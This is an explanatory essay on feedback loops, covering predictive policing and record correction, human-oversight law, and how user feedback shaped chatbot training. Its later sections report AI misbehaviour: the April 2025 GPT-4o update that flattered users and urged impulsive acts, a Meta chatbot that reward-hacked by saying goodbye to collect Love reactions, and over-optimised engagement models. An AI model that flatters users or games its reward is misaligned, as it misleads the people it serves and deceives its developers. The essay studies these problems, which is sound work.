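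The best-studied product is PredPol, whose developers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in an area at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate and each tᵢ is the time of a past incident. Each incident raises the forecast temporarily; θ sets the size of the increase and ω sets how quickly it fades. If θ were 0.2, each recorded burglary would add 0.2 expected burglaries in the same area, mostly soon afterwards. The formula doesn't use race or any other personal information.

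*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a good explanation of why this works better for earthquakes than for crime. Seismographs are everywhere, so they record earthquakes wherever they happen, but the police are not. Police records combine crimes that residents report with crimes that officers discover. Few people report someone for carrying drugs, so records of drug possession depend heavily on where officers look.

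### Selective labels

Data have selective labels when the outcome is visible only for cases on which someone acted in a particular way. A bank, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Fybish and Susnjak note that a lending model's later training data can therefore consist entirely of approved loans. If the model wrongly rates market traders as bad risks and the bank rejects them all, the next model's training data will contain no evidence of the error. The bank's accuracy figures won't reveal it either, because they cover only the people it approved.

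Similarly, a court can find out whether a defendant would commit another crime while on bail only by releasing them. Sending a patrol plays the same role in policing as granting a loan or bail. Breast-screening programmes are partly protected from this problem because cancers that radiologists miss are usually found later, but a drug deal that no officer sees may leave no trace.

### The Oakland simulation

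Lum and Isaac (2016) started the modern argument about this problem in *To predict and serve?*, using data from Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two groups of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in areas outside them.

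The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011. It would have directed police attention to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. So far, the algorithm was only reproducing a bias already in the records. To simulate the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

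Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home, where the survey method located their drug use. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the group had chosen drugs because an independent survey existed, that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. That is a fair defence of comparing the survey with the police records. But one would also expect the loop to be strongest for drug crime, and the 20% increase was an assumption. The simulation is better evidence of how the loop could work than of how far it had distorted patrols in any city.

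### Two districts with the same amount of crime

In an invented example, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but because of past habits the police have recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. The department has 100 patrols a month, and each has a 20% chance of discovering a crime, whichever district it covers.

If the department sends patrols in proportion to the records, 60 go to North and discover 12 crimes, while 40 go to South and discover 8. The records are now 72 and 48, still a 60:40 split. The table shows the average results of this rule and three others.

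| How the department uses its patrols | Records after 1 month (North, South) | After 10 months | North's share after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | 72, 48 | 180, 120 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 80, 40 | 260, 40 | 87% |
| Half to each district | 70, 50 | 160, 140 | 53% |
| In proportion to corrected records | 80, 60 | 260, 240 | 52% |

Proportional patrols preserve the false difference and make it look better supported. An analyst might attribute a gap of 60 to 40 to luck, but would find 180 to 120 much harder to dismiss. If every patrol goes to the top-ranked district, there are no new discoveries in South. If the software also discards old records, South will eventually appear to have no crime.

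Ensign and colleagues proved a version of this with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in North, and each black ball one in South. Every day the department draws a ball, sends an officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers, not on the crime rate. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the average red share is 60%, and about 95% of runs end between 50% and 69%. With only six red and four black, the early draws matter more, and South ends up with the larger share in about a quarter of runs.

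When crime rates differ, proportional patrols no longer preserve the starting split. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. Ensign and colleagues define a fair allocation as one that matches each district's share of crime, so the second district should get about 52% of patrols. In the urn model, it eventually gets all of them, because it produces slightly more discoveries per visit, those discoveries bring it more visits, and nothing in the model counteracts this.

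That result describes the very long run. If both districts start with equal records, the second holds 60% of the total only after the first district's records have grown nearly 60-fold. The second district's share grows faster when the gap in crime is wider or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated Oakland's two busiest areas for drug crime over 1,000 days, with 1% of the records expiring each day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose towards 100%.

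### Correcting the records

The correction is to count each discovered crime in inverse proportion to the chance that a patrol was there to discover it:

Weight of a discovered crime = 1 / chance that the department sent a patrol to that district

In the first month of the example, North's 12 discoveries count as 12 / 0.6 = 20, and South's eight count as 8 / 0.4 = 20. Both records now grow by the same amount each month, so the original gap shrinks relative to the totals. HyPAC, the method for splitting labels between models and people, used the same correction when it counted each mistake found as 1/0.9 mistakes.

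Ensign and colleagues used a variant that discards records at random. A crime discovered in a district that gets 60% of patrols has a 60% chance of being left out, so on average the two districts again contribute equally. This changes only the software's input, so a department could apply it to a commercial product without access to its inner workings. In one-year simulations with PredPol, the correction kept patrol shares around the right level, though they were still noisy, whereas without it they varied wildly from run to run.

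Neither version works if a district gets no patrols. If South had none, its weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no discoveries to apply it to. Very rare patrols cause a milder problem. If South has a 1% chance of a patrol, a single discovery there counts as 100 crimes, and the estimate jumps.

The department therefore needs to send some patrols at random. Suppose it sets aside 10% of them and splits these evenly. South then gets at least 5% of all patrols whatever the records show, and no discovery counts more than 20 times. These random patrols serve as an audit sample, though some will be wasted on quiet streets. A bank can similarly learn about applicants it would otherwise reject by approving a few of them at random. Random releases on bail are much harder to justify, since a mistake could get someone hurt.

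The weights correct for where officers went but not for what they did there. If officers in North search twice as many people per patrol, they will discover more crime per visit, and the correction will treat this as a real difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at the true rate in every area, and acknowledge that their remedy may fail where this is false.

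### How well the argument fits real policing

Many systems rely mainly on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and car theft. Victims can report these whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the reports provide information about places the police neglect. In the urn model, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the 11% district about 54% of patrols in the long run, instead of 100%. In the North and South example, the false difference would gradually disappear.

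This calculation assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, which they don't. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of crime and reporting in Bogotá. Districts where victims were less likely to report crime got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had. Using reported crimes weakens the feedback loop but can leave people who distrust the police with too little protection.

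The main field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where researchers ran a randomised trial in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst did on others, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and comparison days. Total arrests in the three divisions did not rise on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

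The trial is useful evidence against the claim that forecasts immediately lead to more biased arrests. Brantingham and Mohler, who helped develop the algorithm, acknowledge that the trial did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and that it compared the algorithm with analysts whose own choices may have been biased. They also say that pessimism may be justified if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

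The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts covered the same divisions, and officers were randomly given one of their maps each day, so what officers discovered on algorithm days could affect the records available on analyst days, and vice versa. A proper test would give some districts forecasts and others none for a long period, then compare where patrols ended up. The Markup (2021) reported that the companies had not released their raw data, which has left independent researchers with little to analyse.

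The case against prediction software also depends on what would replace it. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, one using a month of crime records and the other a longer history. They tested eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and public reporting. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average police presence in Black and White neighbourhoods.

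But PredPol's patrols became more unevenly matched to crime over time in all eight settings. Under hot spots policing, this happened in six settings with a month of records and three with the longer history. PredPol's early advantage might not last. The direction of its bias also depended on the data. PredPol shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. The simulation treated crime records as complete and accurate and ignored any crime that patrols prevent, so it can't show which method is fairer in practice, though it makes hot spots policing hard to defend as a neutral alternative.

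### Where such systems stand in 2026

Predictive policing is still in use and still contested. The R Street Institute describes the results of place-based forecasting as mixed and says police should confirm that their tools work. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore's police began using predictive models around 2018 without first evaluating how the models would behave there over time.

Some newer systems choose people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page covered an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units. These units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Selective labels are a risk here too. A search that finds drugs or cash looks like a success for the forecast, but nobody knows how often the police would have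 found either by stopping other drivers.

### Why an officer's review does not break the loop

An officer who checks the software's output as a safeguard will not find crimes that are missing from the records. Suppose a sergeant in the example reviews all 20 discoveries from the first month and correctly confirms that every one was a real crime. The records still show 12 new crimes in North and eight in South, because the sergeant has no list of the crimes that went unrecorded in South.

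Reviewing the forecasts has the same weakness. A sergeant who wonders whether North deserves 60% of the patrols will find support in both the records and colleagues' experience, because officers have spent 60% of their time there. Each patrol that finds crime there seems to confirm the forecast. Semsar and colleagues point out that officers may also be more vigilant inside a predicted area, which would lead them to discover still more crime.

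The problem with the patrols in North is their pattern over many months. No single patrol is dangerous or even mistaken, so reviewing them one at a time would not reveal the problem, whereas a reviewer of a coding agent's request can often recognise a dangerous command by reading it. Correcting the pattern takes someone with the authority to override the forecast and send officers elsewhere.

### What the law asks of human overseers

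The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. That class may not include software that ranks only places, but Article 14 is still the clearest example of what lawmakers expect an overseer to do. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
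- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard its output.

They must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, according to the version in *Article 14 human oversight*.

These duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists 29 June 2026 as the date a delay received final approval, and the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028.

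An overseer could do everything on the list and still leave the false difference between North and South in place. Understanding the system's limits would help, but disregarding an output or stopping the system doesn't correct the records behind its decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act has separate requirements for data governance and accuracy. Feedback loops should be corrected under those requirements.

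Some critics think oversight rules can do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argues that most research finds people unable to supervise algorithms as these policies expect. His more serious objection is that the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool seem acceptable, so an agency adopts something it should have rejected. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

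In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without any evidence that the person improves its decisions. They also point to a legal incentive to add a person, since doing so may remove some protections in the EU's data protection law that cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing". They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for that effect.

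They also argue that most decision systems contain no real loop, because the decision doesn't flow back to the source of the information. Predictive policing is an exception, but having a human in the loop is not necessarily reassuring there, because the officer who acts on the forecast and records the result helps to keep the loop going.

Some human oversight works, particularly when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. Lum and Isaac describe how a Chicago police commander visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel in 2013 to warn him against committing further crimes. An algorithm had put him on a list of about 400 people who might become involved in violence, but he had no violent criminal record. Someone with the authority to check his file and remove his name could have prevented the visit. Without human review, nobody could correct such mistakes.

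Green accepts part of this reply. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or use them unsupervised. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. Article 14 could support a similar demand because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a signature on a form doesn't prove that they can. For a patrol forecast, good evidence would include the results of random patrols, collected regularly and compared with the software's predictions for the same streets.

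## User feedback in training: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Chatbots can also influence the data that later shape them. When a user clicks thumbs-up under a reply, the developer can store the click as a label and train the next version to get more such clicks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward of this kind to an update of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with users or praising them when they are wrong or when the advice is bad for them.

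### How the update got through

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed what happened on too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Besides praising them, the faulty version reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

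The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain.

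Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results and user response, despite the expert testers' unease.

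The user trial was poorly suited to settling the matter because it measured clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which are much the same as what the new reward measured. A model trained to please users should do well on those measures.

### How a larger weight reverses the choice

A thumbs-up is a label given by the person the answer is meant to please. An annotator who outlines a bicycle in an image has no stake in where the outline goes, but a user who asks about their own business plan hopes for a particular answer and usually can't tell yet whether the advice is good.

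A simple way to write a reward that includes users' ratings is:

Reward = quality + w × approval

Here w is the weight on approval. Suppose a user wants to spend their savings on opening a candle shop, and the model could give either of two answers. The scores are invented.

| | Quality | Approval | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid: "Your expected sales won't cover the rent" | 8 | 5 | 10.5 | 13 |
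| Flattering: "What a brave idea, go for it" | 5 | 9 | 9.5 | 14 |

The candid answer is three points ahead on quality and four behind on approval, so the flattering one wins once w exceeds 0.75.

The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. With w at 0.5, approval takes two points off the candid answer's three-point lead. Suppose a new memory feature takes off another 1.5. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but with both, the flattering answer leads by half a point. OpenAI suspects that its own changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, combined in a similar way.

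Meta has tried giving user feedback different weights in training and tested the results on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a separate model trained on expert annotators' preferences.

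| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the version that gave hearts the largest weight began saying goodbye to users who didn't want to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

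Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on Love reactions, the prediction model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from real users. The model also correctly predicted that the new versions would receive more of them. The mistake was to assume that replies were better if they received Love reactions.

### Why more training can make answers worse

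Training on an imperfect reward often helps at first, because it removes answers that are bad by any standard. If training continues, the model can start to exploit the difference between the reward and true quality, which is called over-optimisation.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training in which each answer's share changes like this:

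Share after training ∝ share before training × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose the candle shop example, with w = 1, also includes a useless answer with a quality of 3 and an approval of 4, which gives it a reward of 7. Suppose too that the model starts by giving the useless answer half the time and the flattering one 5% of the time.

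| β | Useless | Candid | Flattering | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 45% | 5% | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 77% | 23% | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0% | 55% | 45% | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 14.0 | 5.1 |

The average reward keeps rising, but quality peaks early and ends up lower than before training. A developer who watched only the reward would miss the decline. If w were 0.5, the candid answer would have the highest reward, and harder training would keep improving quality.

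Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy when answers that endorse a user's false belief tend to get more of the exponential weight in the formula. Those answers don't need a higher average reward. A few with extremely high rewards can be enough, because hard training favours the answers with the highest rewards. But if the model almost never endorses the false belief before this training, there is little sycophancy to amplify.

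Meta encountered over-optimisation when training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, trained to keep people engaged. For version 12, the win rate predicted by a reward model based on user conversations jumped to 70.7%, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

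A second reward model, based on internal conversations, had predicted a win rate of only 43.7% for version 12, which was a warning. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a danger sign and tries to keep predicted win rates below 65%. This helps detect over-optimisation, but it wouldn't reveal flattery that actually keeps people talking.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

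Well before the ChatGPT update, researchers suspected that human ratings encouraged sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers that paid raters had compared. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether a rater preferred it. But raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

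They also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2. A persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Training against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

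Newer research suggests that the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader score how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human preferences. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. Ties were common, and some of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right. The last column covers only false claims about morals or relationships.

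| Who chose between the answers | All claims | False moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Users voting on a public site (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Paid raters imagining that they had asked the question (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Raters in five countries, recruited to study diverse values (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In the last column, the preference for agreement is by far the strongest among people voting as ordinary users, whose situation is most like that of someone clicking thumbs-up in ChatGPT. The collections also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't reliably show who rates best. But the results are a good reason not to assume that all human feedback rewards flattery equally.

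### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattery influences people or only pleases them, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title had reported two of the experiments.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants then rated themselves and the replies, mostly on seven-point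 scales.

| Flattering reply compared with critical reply | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Imagined dispute (second experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Of the participants who received the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who received the flattering one. Participants still rated the flattering replies as 9–15% better. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering source 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A warm, chatty style did not significantly change how they judged the dispute. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

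These results are strong evidence that the stance of a reply affects people, but weaker evidence about flattery itself, because the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. Some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions after a single session, not what people later did.

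Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When the forum's readers had condemned the writer, the models' replies supported the writer 51% of the time. Those models are now old, but in October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported on 14 models, using 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, so the problem may grow as chatbots store more about their users.

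### Which remedies look promising

OpenAI's most obvious omission was not testing for sycophancy, and it began adding such tests to its release process after the rollback. A simple test is to ask the model for feedback on the same poem twice, saying once that the user loves it and once that they dislike it. Any consistent difference in the feedback must come from the user's stated opinion. A good set of tests also includes cases in which the user is right, because otherwise a model could pass by always disagreeing.

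*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a test of this kind to check a fix to the reward itself. The researchers built a reward model with a separate, visible score for sycophancy and fitted it to the preferences of an AI model following written principles against sycophancy. The fitted reward still favoured sycophancy. When the researchers penalised that score, the trained models' feedback depended less on what the user had said they liked.

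OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when trials with users look good. Even accurate testers can do little good if they have no power to delay a launch. This policy would have helped in April 2025, but one case seen in hindsight can't show how often testers' hunches are right. OpenAI could find out by recording their concerns before each release and checking afterwards whether they were right.

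Delayed ratings would let users judge advice by its results. The would-be candle seller may love the flattering answer today and feel differently after six months of paying rent. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but long-term signals are hard to use. Han and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to predict from a chatbot's replies whether someone will keep using it. Continued use is also a poor measure of good advice, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were keener to return to the flattering source. Developers collecting delayed ratings should therefore ask users how things turned out. Even then, someone who followed flattering advice and never apologised to a friend may not realise that the advice was bad.

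The most direct evidence supports giving approval less weight. In Meta's test, the smaller weight reduced helpfulness much less than the larger one and didn't lead to repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest going further by counting approval only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. A minimum quality score of 7 would rule out the flattering answer about the candle shop, however much the user liked it. They haven't tested this method, which depends on a sound measure of quality.

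Grades from AI judges can also train a model to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on grades from AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. That model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on grades from judges whose instructions played those values down.

Removing approval from the reward might not end sycophancy either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) argues mathematically that sycophancy can arise without any reward for agreement. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, answers close to what they already believe are less likely to be found wrong, so a company that wants its model to look reliable has an incentive to favour such answers. The result is theoretical, but it is another reason to keep testing for sycophancy after fixing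 the reward.

### What users know that experts don't

Ignoring users in response would be a mistake, because only they know whether an explanation made sense to them or whether a suggested repair stopped the leak. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary people need. Hired raters are also a poor substitute for users, as Shi and colleagues found when they asked raters to guess users' preferences.

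OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also give one to unwelcome truths and justified refusals. Meta's model for predicting Love reactions sometimes gave low scores to replies that had rightly refused a request. A safer use of a thumbs-down is to send the answer to a reviewer, who can work out whether it was wrong or just disappointing.

User feedback also helped to end the April 2025 episode. OpenAI was monitoring it, along with other signals, over the weekend after the release, when staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

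## When people and models learn from each other

Users' reactions can change a chatbot, whose replies can in turn change the users' judgements. If those judgements become training data, an error can grow as it passes back and forth. People who rely on a model may also lose the skills they need to correct it. Both problems weaken audits, which depend on the judgement of the people who do them.

### How a small bias grows

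Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the steps of such a loop in experiments with 1,401 people. The main one had three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
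2. The researchers trained an image model on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups, half of them sadder, the model answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. After each answer they saw the model's answer and could change their own.

In the third stage, people changed their answer on 33% of the groups where the model's answer differed from theirs. The share of "more sad" among their first answers also rose, from 51% in the first block of 50 groups to 61% in the last. People gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for that group, so they had carried its bias over from earlier groups, which goes beyond anchoring within a single task.

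The model exaggerated the bias because its training labels were unreliable. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on four sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels saying "more sad" | Model's bias towards "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 53% | 3 points |
| People's answers, 63% correct | 53% | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 53% | 50 points |

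If the labels have nothing to do with the faces, a model can do best by always answering "more sad", which matches 53% of the labels. The model trained on random labels did this. People's answers contained some information about the faces, so the model trained on them exaggerated the bias less. More accurate labels should therefore limit the amplification, even if they still lean slightly one way.

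The model trained on people's answers was also correct on 66% of new groups, compared with 63% for those people. Someone who copied the model could have become slightly more accurate but much more biased, and an accuracy score alone would have shown only the improvement.

### Why people learned more from the model than from each other

In a comparison without AI, other people took the model's place. They studied 100 of the original answers and then judged new groups themselves. They said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the people they had learned from. Another 50 people then saw these answers and showed no significant increase in bias. The researchers also ran two versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

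| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched after disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 33% | 61% |
| Model | Another person | 17% | 55% |
| People | Model | 32% | 55% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant rise |

People switched mainly when they believed the answer came from AI. The lasting bias depended on both this belief and the answers themselves. A model's answers tend to vary less than people's, which makes a consistent bias easier to learn.

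The experiment did not complete the loop, because nobody trained a second model on the third group's answers. It shows that a bias can grow as it passes from people to a model and on to other people, but not that it would keep growing over many rounds. People can also correct themselves when a biased model isn't reinforcing the mistake. The original 50 participants lost most of their bias with practice, as their share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first quarter of the task to 52% afterwards.

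### What an accurate model can teach

In another experiment, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked alone for 30 rounds, then with each of three algorithms for 30 rounds, and always gave their own estimate first. One algorithm was always correct. Another overestimated by about 25 percentage points. The third made errors of the same average size but in no consistent direction.

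With the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 when working alone. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The inconsistent algorithm had no significant effect on either measure. In a longer version, 50 people who used only the accurate algorithm reduced their error by an average of 3.6 points and kept improving as they went on.

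The researchers had programmed the correct percentages into the accurate algorithm, so its users effectively learned the right answer after every attempt. Berger and colleagues found that most experiments on people and AI lack this feedback. People who use a real model will learn its consistent mistakes as well as what it gets right.

Participants thought that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large. A project therefore can't rely on annotators to report whether a model has biased them, and needs to test them on items with known answers.

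The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers prompted it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. Participants were shown six faces and chose the one most likely to belong to a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The researchers did not measure how long the change lasted.

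People's adjustments can also raise a system's measured accuracy when the system itself has not improved. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. One always held a dollar. The other held three dollars if an "AI" had predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The researchers used no AI and gave each player the same prediction in every round, yet overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from players who were always predicted to take both boxes. Their second box was always empty, so many of them learned to take both, as predicted.

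### The Polish study of endoscopists

The people in these experiments were learning unfamiliar tasks. Experts might be harder to influence, but they have established skills to lose. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss among 19 doctors in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

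In late 2021, four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They then used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction with unaided ones in the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
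| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

The last row of the table is a reason for doubt. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, but a change in the patients could also explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second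 three. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if chance had raised some of those rates. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

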